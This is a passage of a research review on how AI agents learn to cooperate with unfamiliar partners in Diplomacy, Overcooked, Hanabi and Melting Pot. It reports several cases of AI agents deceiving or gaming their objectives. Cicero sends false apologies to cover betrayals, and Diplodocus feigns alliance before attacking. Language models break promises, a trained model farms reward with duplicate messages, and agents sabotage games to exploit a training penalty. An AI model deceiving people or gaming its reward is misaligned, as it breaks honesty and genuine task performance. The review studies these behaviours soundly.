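MacQueen and Wright estimated δ and γ for a three-player version of Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards. Among strategies from separate self-play runs, δ averaged about 0.009 and γ about 0.004, which puts the bound near 0.026 in the game's units of payoff. On average, the bound was 2.5 times the largest loss they observed. Both numbers were much higher in a toy version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, where self-play strategies do badly with partners they did not train with. They conjecture that full-scale Texas hold 'em resembles Leduc poker in this respect.

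They did not run the test on Diplomacy, but one support order shows why the game is hard to split into games between pairs of players. Suppose Italy can attack an Austrian army and Germany can support the attack. Austria loses 1 if both do so and nothing otherwise. If Austria's payoff were the sum of an Italian part and a German part, Germany's support would reduce it by the same amount whether or not Italy attacked. But the support reduces it by 1 if Italy attacks and by 0 if Italy does not. Poker players cannot add their cards to someone else's hand, so they have much less to coordinate.

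The number of players is therefore a poor guide to when self-play will fail. Failure depends more on whether players can achieve things together that none of them can achieve alone. The same property makes a game useful for learning to cooperate.

### Staying close to human play

HumanDNVI-NPU did far better than DORA when playing among SearchBots, but the benefit of its human starting point shrank with further training. Its score fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. When self-play also changed the proposal network used in training, the score after 300,000 updates was 18.6%.

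Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, dealt with this drift by making departures from human play costly throughout training. They first trained a policy τ to imitate people. Each player in the search for an equilibrium then maximises

expected score − λ × D(π, τ),

where π is the player's own policy and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π departs from τ. Once the search settles, the probability of choosing an action a is proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected score.

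For example, suppose people choose one set of orders 90% of the time and another 10%, and the rarer choice would score 0.02 more. With λ = 0.1, the policy picks the rarer choice about 12% of the time. With λ = 0.01 it picks it about 45% of the time, and with λ = 0.001 almost always. A policy with a large λ therefore plays almost like a human, while one with a small λ follows human habits only when the choices score nearly the same.

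The resulting agents, called Diplodocus, model the players as having a range of λ values. But they choose their own orders with a very low λ. They therefore predict that others will play somewhat like people, and look for the orders that score best among such players.

Sixty-two people played in a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six anonymous humans. Diplodocus-High had an average score of 27% and ranked first among the 43 participants with at least five games. Diplodocus-Low averaged 26% and came third. DORA averaged 13%, close to parity, and came 32nd. An agent trained simply to do as well as possible against the imitation policy averaged 23% and came sixth. Each agent played only 50 games, so the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans or this simpler agent, though the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large.

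Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three expert players to judge the agents' games without knowing which agent was which. All three said they would most like to work with a version of Diplodocus. One thought that DORA tried to cooperate but seemed to "misjudge what humans are likely to do". One expert rated Diplodocus-High's ability to cooperate as low and Diplodocus-Low's as pretty good, but another thought nearly the reverse.

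Diplodocus was good at signalling cooperation, but that did not make it a loyal ally. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the expert Markus Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus entered an Austrian home centre, which looked like an act of war. It then repeatedly supported Austrian units for no tactical purpose, which Zijlstra read as an offer to work together. Zijlstra accepted and left Austria slightly exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. Diplodocus showed competence at cooperation without much disposition to cooperate, though a player who wants to win at Diplomacy sometimes has to betray an ally.

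From human games, these agents learned how a particular population plays. They did not learn to work with strangers in general, since HumanDNVI-NPU scored only 3.2% among DORAs, which have habits of their own. This narrower knowledge may be enough for an agent that will deal with people, but DORA did not gain it by training with a shared stake. Its reward could rise together with an ally's in every game it played, and what it learned suited partners from its own run.

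### Cicero and the use of words

A self-play agent faces a worse problem when players can send messages, because it would almost certainly not invent English. Meta's Cicero (2022) played the full game with private negotiation. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cicero combined a language model of 2.7 billion parameters with a planning algorithm, trained extensively on human games, and reached human-level performance.

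Zijlstra, who helped develop Cicero, described to Dharna and colleagues how it handled honesty. Cicero chose a plan and then generated candidate messages that matched it. A filter removed messages that would put Cicero at a disadvantage. When the plan was to attack an ally, every honest message failed the filter, so Cicero sent nothing. On the next turn it often apologised for not seeing the ally's message in time. Zijlstra guesses that people in the training data often said this after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero did not use it repeatedly on the same player.

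Cicero's developers had a strategic reason to keep its messages consistent with its plans, since players caught lying find it harder to win trust later. But the apology was untrue, and the silences also misled people. Cicero had learned from human data a language that strangers understood and some of the ways people use it to smooth over a betrayal.

It is less clear how much talking contributed to Cicero's success. A 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues, as summarised by Duffy and colleagues, found that Cicero succeeded mainly through better strategy. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) cites this analysis to argue that Diplomacy is so complex that planning ability matters more than coordination, and introduces a simpler game of shifting alliances. This is a good reason to distrust Diplomacy scores as a measure of the ability to cooperate. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the match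 between two runs of DORA, because both sides planned about equally well.

### Language models at the table

Cicero's language model needed special training on Diplomacy. By 2025, general-purpose language models could play whole games, including the negotiation, without it. Duffy and colleagues had a range of models play France, each against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest. These models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current systems would play.

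The models could propose alliances from the first turn, in a language the other players understood, although nobody had trained them together on the game. Pretraining had therefore solved one problem that an agent like DORA cannot solve, but it had not made the models dependable allies. In a smaller test of four models, with eight games each, two instances of GPT-4o identified promises and checked whether the models' next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises on average and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. All four models broke 66% to 76% of their promises of support, but only 10% to 30% of their promises of neutrality.

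Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models kept the promises that required the least sacrifice. But some of the apparent betrayals may have been mistakes. A player can stay neutral by leaving another player alone, but to give support it must write an order that exactly matches the other player's order. The models rarely used support orders and often got them wrong. The promise-breaking rate therefore does not separate a lack of competence from a lack of cooperative disposition.

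Negotiation may also have hurt o3, a strong player. Without messages, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2, but with messages its lead shrank to 0.65 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues had suspected that good relationships might make a model reluctant to take territory from its allies. If that is the cause, o3's cooperative disposition lowered its score.

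Language models also negotiate differently from people. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) classified messages by eight tactics, such as building rapport, giving reasons and apologising. Human players who used these tactics tended to gain more centres that year, though the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24. When the researchers gave language models situations from human games, the models used a different mix of tactics. General pretraining had not taught the models everything that human games contain, since further training on human messages made them negotiate more like people, though this does not necessarily mean they cooperated better.

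*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analysed two runs that trained a large language model, Qwen3-235B, on the full game by reinforcement learning, each with 3,200 game records. The model earned 1 point for each centre gained and lost 1 for each centre lost, with a bonus for holding more centres than at the start and 0.02 for each message sent during movement phases. It improved in one run but stalled in the other because it never learned to use the command that ends a phase. In the successful run, the model began sending duplicate messages, which earned reward, and writing duplicate diary entries, which did not. It also increasingly took on the persona of Napoleon.

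Yan and colleagues did not test whether training improved cooperation with unfamiliar partners. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does not test this either, because its players are seven instances of Claude Opus 4.6 with different personas but the same training.

Yan and colleagues took ten descriptions of behaviour that their analysis had drawn from the training games and added them to the instructions of a Qwen3 model that had never trained on Diplomacy. Playing France, the model averaged 43.7 points over ten games with the descriptions and 38.2 over ten games without them. It could evidently use at least some of these behaviours without the training once someone described them. But the score rewards survival and territory, so the model may have raised it by harming an ally.

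## Overcooked and Hanabi: shared rewards and unfamiliar partners

When an alliance fails in Diplomacy, one side may have acted in bad faith, or the two sides may have misread each other. In common-interest games, all players get the same reward, so nobody can gain by betraying a partner, and any failure must have another cause. Much of the research on such failures uses the video game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi.

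### A rival's mistake and a partner's mistake

Programs trained by self-play have beaten human experts at Go without playing against a human in training. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, suggested that unfamiliarity with people did so little harm because such games are competitive.

They illustrate this with a small game in which a program chooses one of two branches and a human then chooses how that branch ends. If the two are opponents, the program plans for the worst ending of each branch, so it takes one that gives it either 3 or 7 points and plans on getting 3. If the human picks the other ending by mistake, the program gets 7.

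Now suppose they share the points. The program takes the branch that contains the best outcome, worth 8, predicting that the human will pick it. If the human picks the other ending, both get 1, the worst result in the game. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum score, and an opponent's mistakes can only add to it. A cooperative plan has no such guarantee, and a partner can ruin it with a mistake or with a sensible but unexpected move.

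### Five kitchens

To test this, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked. Two cooks, who cannot talk to each other, move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it.

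The experiment used five kitchens, each with its own difficulty. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others. In Coordination Ring, the cooks have to get past each other on a circular path. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the central counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

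For each kitchen, the researchers collected about 16 games between pairs of people, split them into two sets and trained one model on each set to imitate the players. They trained an agent with one model as its partner and tested it with the other, which stood in for a human. The agent had therefore learned something about how people play but had not trained with its test partner.

Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the held-out human model, where they often struggled to match a program that only imitated people. Agents trained in a group, playing with one another, had the same trouble. The agent trained with a human model did considerably better. Human clumsiness explains only part of the self-play agents' drop in score, because an agent trained directly with the held-out model scored far higher with it than they did.

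Then 60 people recruited online played in all five kitchens, and each person was paired with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than both other types in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but weaker than in simulation.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that people compensated for the self-play agents' rigidity. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent carrying soup kept to one route even when a human was standing in it, and people learned to step aside. The human model could not learn this, so tests with a simulated human may overstate how badly an agent will do with real people, although an agent that people always have to work around is still not a very good partner.

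### Hanabi and its private codes

In Hanabi, two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5, for 50 cards in total. Players can see their partners' hands but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the team's eight hint tokens to tell a partner which cards in their hand are a particular colour or number. The team regains a token when a player discards a card or completes a stack, and loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit. A perfect game scores 25, one point for each card in the stacks.

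*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), which includes Hanabi among its tests of language models, attributes the game's difficulty mainly to the hints, which are limited and use up shared tokens. Players can't give enough hints to describe every card, so good players make each hint convey more than its literal meaning. For example, if both players know that they name a colour only when the card is ready to play, "green" means both that the card is green and that the partner should play it.

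Self-play agents discover such codes, but the codes are arbitrary. Swapping red and yellow throughout leaves the rules of Hanabi unchanged, so a code in which "red" means "play your newest card" works as well as one in which "yellow" does. Random events early in training lead a run to one or the other. From then on, the agent's only partner uses the same code, so changing it would lower the score.

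Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how much worse Hanabi agents score with unfamiliar partners. They used a leading self-play method, SAD (Simplified Action Decoder), to train twelve agents that differed only in their random seeds and network details. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves, but 2.52 when playing with one another. In one pairing, an agent named a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, and the partner took this as an instruction to play the second. Separately trained Diplomacy agents failed in a similar way, but the Hanabi agents had no conflict of interest.

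### Levers

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a simple game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. They get 1 point each if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers are indistinguishable, so the strangers can only guess, and their expected score is 1/10.

If one lever is instead worth 0.9 points and the other nine are still worth 1, two strangers who each pick a 1-point lever at random match only one time in nine, for an expected score of about 0.11. The 0.9-point lever is the only one they can both single out, and if both choose it, they score 0.9 for certain. Self-play never settles on that lever, because an agent playing with its own copy can match on a 1-point lever every time.

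Other-Play changes what training rewards. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected score when one player uses policy π₁ and the other uses π₂. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂) directly. Other-Play maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ in Φ,

where Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after such a relabelling. In the lever game, Φ contains every way of shuffling the nine identical levers. A policy that picks one of them scores 1/9 on average, because the shuffle sends the partner to a random lever. The 0.9 lever stays where it is.

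In Hanabi, the method shuffles the colours separately for each agent in every training game, so a code that depends on a particular colour stops working. This raised SAD's average score with separately trained partners from 2.52 to 15.32, and raised the score of a SAD variant that also learned to predict which cards were playable from 17.65 to 22.07. The agents' scores when playing with copies of themselves barely changed.

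Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seeds, so an agent that scores well with others trained the same way may still play poorly with people.

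Other-Play also needs someone to specify the symmetries, and it removes only the codes that break them. For example, one agent learned to use a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", and Other-Play doesn't remove that code because it stays the same when the colours are shuffled.

### Reading a hint literally

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), by much the same team, addresses the wider problem. Its agent works out what cards it might hold as if its partner's past moves had been random. If the partner tells it that a card is green, the agent concludes only that the card is green. But when the agent plans ahead, it assumes that its partner will respond sensibly to the facts, so it still learns to give useful hints.

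A toy game shows the difference. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob, who is behind a barrier, has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can instead end the game for a small guaranteed reward.

Pairs trained together by self-play use the light to signal which animal it is, and they earn 10. But "on" means dog in about half the training runs and cat in the rest, so agents paired across runs score either 10 or −10, which averages roughly 0. With off-belief learning, Alice removes the barrier instead, which earns 10 − 5 = 5 with any partner trained the same way.

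The method can be repeated. A level 2 agent interprets past moves as if a level 1 agent had made them, so it can infer, for instance, that its partner tends to point out useful cards. Each further level builds on the one before. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given starting policy and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices, each step has only one solution. Separate runs should therefore arrive at the same conventions, apart from training error. They tested two-player Hanabi with copies, with separate runs, and with a program trained to imitate people:

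| Training method | With a copy | With separate runs | With the imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores almost 21 points without any conventions, which is surprisingly high for a game that seems to depend on them. By level 4, the agents have recovered nearly all of the remaining points and lost very little of their compatibility. The results in the last column are weaker and show that agreement among agents trained by one method carries over only partly to human-like play.

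Human conventions have a different origin. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, compared these agents with people on an online platform whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions. For every card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail given only what the rules reveal, then checked how often such cards failed. The difference measures how much players gain by inferring more than the hints literally state, although a partner who tends to hint at playable cards also increases it.

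This gap was 1.6 percentage points for level 1 agents, 21.7 for level 5 and 26.2 for people. Skill does not explain the difference, since level 5 agents averaged 24.16 points and the human games only 18.52. Most of the human lead came from hints that pointed to a card other than the ones they named. For plays that followed a colour hint of this kind, the gap was 61 percentage points among people and 14 at level 5. No level of agent learned to use such hints nearly as well as people did. Members of this community can understand each other the first time they play together because they have studied the same system. A program could in principle read the system too.

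### Varying the partners

Off-belief learning was designed for games with hidden information, where an agent can draw inferences from its partner's moves. In Overcooked both cooks see everything, and most researchers have instead tried to broaden the agent's experience.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced a method called Fictitious Co-Play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and finished. They then trained a new agent to do as well as possible with all these partners. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

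With a model of human play as its partner, this agent helped deliver an average of 10.6 soups per game. When Strouse and colleagues left the partly trained versions of its partners out of training, the average fell to 4.7. With a partner that acted at random, the same change reduced the average from 8.6 to 1.0. Training with 32 fully trained partners, each free to settle on its own conventions, was therefore not enough to prepare the agent for unfamiliar partners, and it gained a great deal from also practicing with partners that were bad at the game.

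In a study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play outscored both self-play and Carroll and colleagues' method of training with a human model, and participants preferred it to both. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to work with people without data about them. It is weaker evidence that such data are unnecessary, because the human models in this comparison came from only five games per kitchen, and each model learned from half of those.

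Separate training runs may also keep producing the same convention. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) therefore searched for incompatible conventions in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*. They rewarded each new agent for scoring well with its own copy and penalised it for scoring well with earlier agents.

On its own, this penalty taught agents to cheat. An agent might put a plate in an odd place, check whether its partner gave the expected response, and sabotage the game if not. It could then seem to have learned a new convention when it was only refusing to cooperate. The researchers stopped this by starting some of the rewarded games partway through, from positions that mismatched pairs had reached. An odd position no longer proved that the partner was a stranger, so an agent that sabotaged the game could lose reward.

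They then trained one agent on the resulting set of conventions and tested it with 25 people in Coordination Ring. It scored 3.68 on average, against 2.08 for a self-play agent and 3.25 for an expert human partner. Twenty people mostly followed the convention that ordinary self-play had found, and the other five mostly followed one of two others. Nobody stuck to a single convention throughout, so an agent that had learned only the most popular one would still have met unfamiliar behavior at times.

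### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations?

All this work treats clashing conventions as a large part of the problem. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, argue that agents in Overcooked instead fail mostly because they have played only with themselves and so have seen a narrow range of situations. If a new partner leaves a plate on an unusual counter, the agent may freeze because it has never seen a plate there, even if the two cooks' plans are compatible.

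Their Button Game isolates this kind of failure. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Any button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob can tell which animal she saw by whether the bulb's number is odd or even, so the players don't need to agree on anything. Yet a Bob trained by self-play learns about the button preferred by the Alice he trained with, and fails when another Alice presses a different one. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random succeeds whichever button is pressed.

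Gessler and colleagues then tested the idea in the five original kitchens. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play. They repeatedly recorded games among a second group of ten and started further training from positions in those recordings, but each agent still trained only with itself. The table gives average scores.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with a copy | With others | Gap | Varied starts: with a copy | With others | Gap |
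|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

The varied starts removed much of the gap, but the amount depended on the layout: 87% in Forced Coordination, where the objection looks right, 58% in Counter Circuit, and only 40% in Coordination Ring. In Coordination Ring, going clockwise and going anticlockwise are equally good, but cooks who choose different directions collide. The recorded positions also partly reflect how other agents play, so this training still provided some information about partners.

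The first two rows of the table also deserve some suspicion. Separately trained agents worked together with almost no trouble in Cramped Room. But when Gessler and colleagues tested the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released, a human could stall them in the same kitchen just by leaving plates on several counters. Agents from ten runs of one algorithm may work well together because they share the same weaknesses.

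Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens where better coverage of situations would not be enough. Only one cook can see which recipe to make, and wrong soups lose points. In the simplest kitchen, the informed cook can give up points to show the other the recipe. Self-play agents avoided this penalty by inventing signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. They scored 154 with copies of themselves and −55 with unfamiliar partners. Varied starts raised the score with unfamiliar partners to only −17, and Other-Play raised it to only 4. Fictitious Co-Play raised it to 46 but scored only 64 with a copy of itself.

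Two other kitchens have no way to show the recipe, so the cooks must work out a code during the game from whether each delivery succeeds. No method averaged more than 23 with unfamiliar partners in these kitchens. Hidden information makes them difficult in the same way as Hanabi, and a policy that follows one fixed code cannot overcome that difficulty.

### Varying the kitchen

If narrow experience is a large part of the trouble, an agent could also broaden it by training in more kitchens. Carroll and colleagues raised this possibility in 2019, guessing that an agent able to work in any kitchen might need more general ways to coordinate, perhaps the same ones people use.

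In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained an agent by self-play for 3 billion steps on kitchens from a program that can generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable ones. They left the five standard kitchens out of training. When they tested the agent in those five with separately trained partners, it outscored agents that had trained there, including Fictitious Co-Play agents. Agents trained in a single kitchen by Fictitious Co-Play or by another method, E3T, scored zero in 100 further kitchens that were new to every agent.

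An agent that always cooks in the same kitchen can learn a fixed routine, such as walking to the third square from the left and pressing a button. That routine is useless in a new kitchen, where the agent has to respond to what it sees, including the other cook. Jha and colleagues also tested the agents with 80 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The cross-environment agent collided with people less often than any other agent, and people rated it the most adaptive and the least frustrating. It scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, which makes the training partner partly random and teaches the agent to predict the partner's moves. E3T had an advantage because it had trained in the test kitchens. Jha and colleagues also suspect that their agent lost points by giving way to people who were playing badly.

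Agents trained through self-play therefore do not always fail with strangers. But training in varied kitchens does not rule out private conventions, since an agent could learn to pass on the left in every kitchen.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found private conventions of this kind in a simple foraging task. Two agents on a grid are rewarded only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. An agent trained by self-play with many different goal positions handled new positions well with a familiar partner, but its score dropped with an unfamiliar one. When the positions were also new, it scored about half as much as an agent trained with varied partners as well as varied positions.

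Jha and colleagues had got a better result in a similar small game, in which the two agents must go to *different* goals. Their agent, trained on varied positions, scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners, on a scale where a perfect partner would get 0.955. Varied surroundings evidently substitute for varied partners better in some tasks than in others, and nobody has worked out a rule for predicting this.

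Combining the two kinds of variety turned out to be hard. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's noisy partners to their own method, its score in the five standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They blamed the extra noise and thought a larger network and longer training might help. Zhang and colleagues made the combination work. They first trained several agents by self-play across many kitchens, saving early, middle and late versions of each, and then trained a new agent with these partners, again across many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which it cannot do well without anticipating its partner's move. An agent trained without this task did clearly worse with separately trained partners.

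The partners differed in their habits. In one position in Counter Circuit, some put an onion in the nearest pot while others carried it to the left. The new agent also learned to adjust to its partner's skill. In one position in Coordination Ring, it tended to add its onion to a nearly full pot if its partner was unskilled, which ensured at least one soup. With a skilled partner, it put the onion in a nearer pot and left the partner to fill the other.

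In 100 held-out kitchens, this agent scored higher with separately trained partners than the cross-environment agent did. Zhang and colleagues also had 73 people play with six kinds of agent, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Their own agent scored highest, and people rated it the most adaptive and least frustrating, although it had never trained in either kitchen. The comparison did not include E3T, which scored best with people in the earlier study, so it is unclear which of the two agents is better.

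### Partners with no reason to cheat

The agents in all these experiments shared rewards from their first training game, but after self-play in one fixed setting they often could not work with unfamiliar partners, so shared rewards alone are not enough. The remedies that worked gave agents more varied experience or kept them from relying on arbitrary signals. None involved a conflict of interest, so agents can learn at least some understanding and communication without mixed-motive games.

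That counts against the broadest reading of claim B, but not against the narrower one. A Hanabi player can believe every hint, because a partner who lied would lose the same points, so the player gets no practice in judging when to doubt the hunter who says "I will hunt stag". None of these studies trained agents on mixed-motive games for comparison, so they cannot show whether such training would have worked better or worse. Skills did carry over from one kitchen to another, but nobody checked whether they carried over to a different game.

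A small change to Overcooked's scoring would tempt players to exploit each other. If each cook earned points only for the soups they served, one could wait by the pot and serve soup the other had made. An agent that had always shared its reward would never have played with a partner who gained at its expense.

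## Melting Pot: many games, tested with unfamiliar populations

DeepMind's Melting Pot is a collection of games for testing how agents cope with unfamiliar partners, including ones who gain at their expense. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced 21 games for two to sixteen players, with about 85 tests. Most of the games have mixed motives, though a few are zero-sum or common-interest.

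### Majority, minority and copies

Agents first train in a game for as long as the researcher likes, so by the time of the test they know the map and what earns reward. Only the company changes. Leibo and colleagues call the game the substrate and the unfamiliar players the background population. The agents learn nothing further during a test, which usually takes one of three forms:

- Resident: the trained agents are the majority, and a few strangers join them.
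- Visitor: one or a few trained agents join a majority of strangers, whose conventions they may have to adopt.
- Universalization: every player is a copy of one trained agent. There are no strangers, but the test exposes agents that rely on somebody else to do a job.

The score is the average reward of the trained agents. The strangers' rewards do not count.

The unfamiliar players are bots that the researchers trained with artificial rewards to behave in particular ways. For example, they rewarded some bots for hunting hare. They also used short scripts to combine simpler behaviours into more complex ones, such as cleaning a river only while other players are cleaning too.

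### Three of the games

In Clean Up, seven players earn 1 point for each apple they pick in an orchard. As pollution builds up in a nearby river, apples grow more slowly and eventually stop growing. Cleaning the river earns nothing and takes a player away from the apples. Each player does better if others do the cleaning, so the game is a social dilemma.

In one test, three bots that never clean join four trained agents. In another, a single bot joins six agents and cleans only while at least two others do. Two cleaners are usually enough. But if one of the agents returns to the orchard when the bot starts to help, the bot stops too, and the one remaining cleaner can't keep up with the pollution. The agents do better if three players stay at the river, even though that is usually one more than needed.

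In Stag Hunt, eight players collect tokens that stand for stag or hare. When one player fires a beam at another, their tokens determine the payoffs. Two stag hunters get 4 each, a hare hunter always gets 2, and a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter gets 0. A player with three stag tokens and one hare token counts as hunting stag with probability 3/4. The player with the lower payoff then sits out for 200 of the game's 1,000 steps, and in a tie, the player who fired stays in. Players can't see which tokens others hold, but they can watch others collect them. A visitor should hunt whichever animal the other players are hunting.

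Collaborative Cooking is a version of Overcooked for four cooks. In one kitchen, a counter separates the cooks so that none can make a soup alone. In the other, they can walk anywhere, and each can make a soup alone, though less efficiently than by working together.

None of the games lets players talk. Leibo and colleagues say communication is the largest area of existing research they left out. Agents can still signal through their actions, but these tests cannot show whether an agent can make a promise or judge someone else's.

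### The same games with individual and shared reward

Leibo and colleagues used three learning algorithms (A3C, V-MPO and OPRE). In each game, they trained a group of agents together, one for each player, for a billion steps. They did this once with each agent keeping its own reward and once with every agent receiving the group's average. They left out shared reward in zero-sum games, where the average is always zero.

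Sharing the reward turns a mixed-motive game into a common-interest one without changing the map or the rules. Comparing training with and without shared rewards is therefore close to a direct test of what mixed motives add.

The table gives average scores for the OPRE agents in four games. In Commons Harvest, sixteen players pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so a patch dies when somebody takes its last apple. The Prisoner's Dilemma works like Stag Hunt, except that players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

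| Game | Company | Individual reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Training partners | 0.0 | 72.8 |
| Clean Up | Joined by three bots that never clean | 0.0 | 18.7 |
| Clean Up | Visiting four bots that mostly clean | 330.6 | 290.7 |
| Commons Harvest | Training partners | 16.2 | 64.0 |
| Commons Harvest | Joined by two greedy bots | 16.1 | 23.7 |
| Commons Harvest | Joined by six greedy bots | 16.7 | 10.4 |
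| Stag Hunt | Training partners | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| Stag Hunt | Visiting seven stag hunters | 34.1 | 16.4 |
| Stag Hunt | Visiting seven hare hunters | 26.4 | 2.4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Training partners | 7.1 | 22.8 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Joined by two defectors | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Visiting seven cooperators | 28.2 | 5.5 |

With individual reward, all three algorithms scored 0 in Clean Up training, because hardly anyone cleaned and no apples grew. With shared reward, they averaged between 37 and 189. Leibo and colleagues conclude that only shared-reward agents learned to do significantly better than random play in this game. Unfamiliar partners did not cause the failure, since agents trained on individual reward directly alongside the three bots that never clean also scored 0.

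In the other three games, OPRE agents scored higher in training with shared reward, but unfamiliar players could erase that advantage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two defectors among eight players cut the agents' score from 22.8 to 6.6. In Commons Harvest, the shared-reward agents kept some of their lead with two greedy bots among sixteen players but lost it with six. Across all the tests, shared-reward agents did worse on average than individual-reward agents. Leibo and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of learning from a shared reward, which an agent receives even when it has done nothing useful. They also think that in games such as Stag Hunt, the agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

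Exploitation can't be the whole explanation, because the shared-reward agents also did badly as visitors among seven stag hunters or seven cooperators, where nobody was trying to exploit them. The rule for ties may be partly responsible. When two stag hunters meet, the one who fires first stays in the game and can earn more. An agent that receives the group's average reward has little reason to care who fires first, so it may never have learned to do so. If so, the score partly measures willingness to gain an advantage over an equally cooperative partner.

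Individual reward did not teach agents when to cooperate either. In Prisoner's Dilemma training, the individual-reward agents scored about a third as much as the shared-reward agents, as we would expect if they always defected and the shared-reward agents always cooperated. Defecting then worked well for them with unfamiliar agents, especially the seven cooperators.

The agents also had trouble with conventions. In Pure Coordination, two players who meet score only to the extent that they have collected the same colour. The individual-reward A3C agents averaged 4.4 in training, but only 1.1 to 2.7 as visitors among seven bots that all favoured one colour. Agents trained for those tests scored 3.2 to 3.7, so higher scores were possible.

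Agents could score poorly even with familiar players if the mix changed. In one of the chemistry games, where players carry molecules between linked reactions, individual-reward OPRE agents averaged 237.9 with their training partners and 1.5 when every player was a copy of the same agent. Each agent had specialised in part of the work and relied on others for the rest.

No agent learned Collaborative Cooking, and all of them scored 0 in training. An A3C agent averaged 212 when it joined three competent cooks in the divided kitchen, but an agent moving at random averaged 199, because the other cooks were making the soup.

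Shared-reward agents scored lower than individual-reward agents, but the unfamiliar bots usually earned more when playing with shared-reward agents. The main exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where the shared-reward agents had not learned to do the work. Someone choosing which agents to live alongside might therefore reasonably prefer the shared-reward agents.

### What mixed motives added

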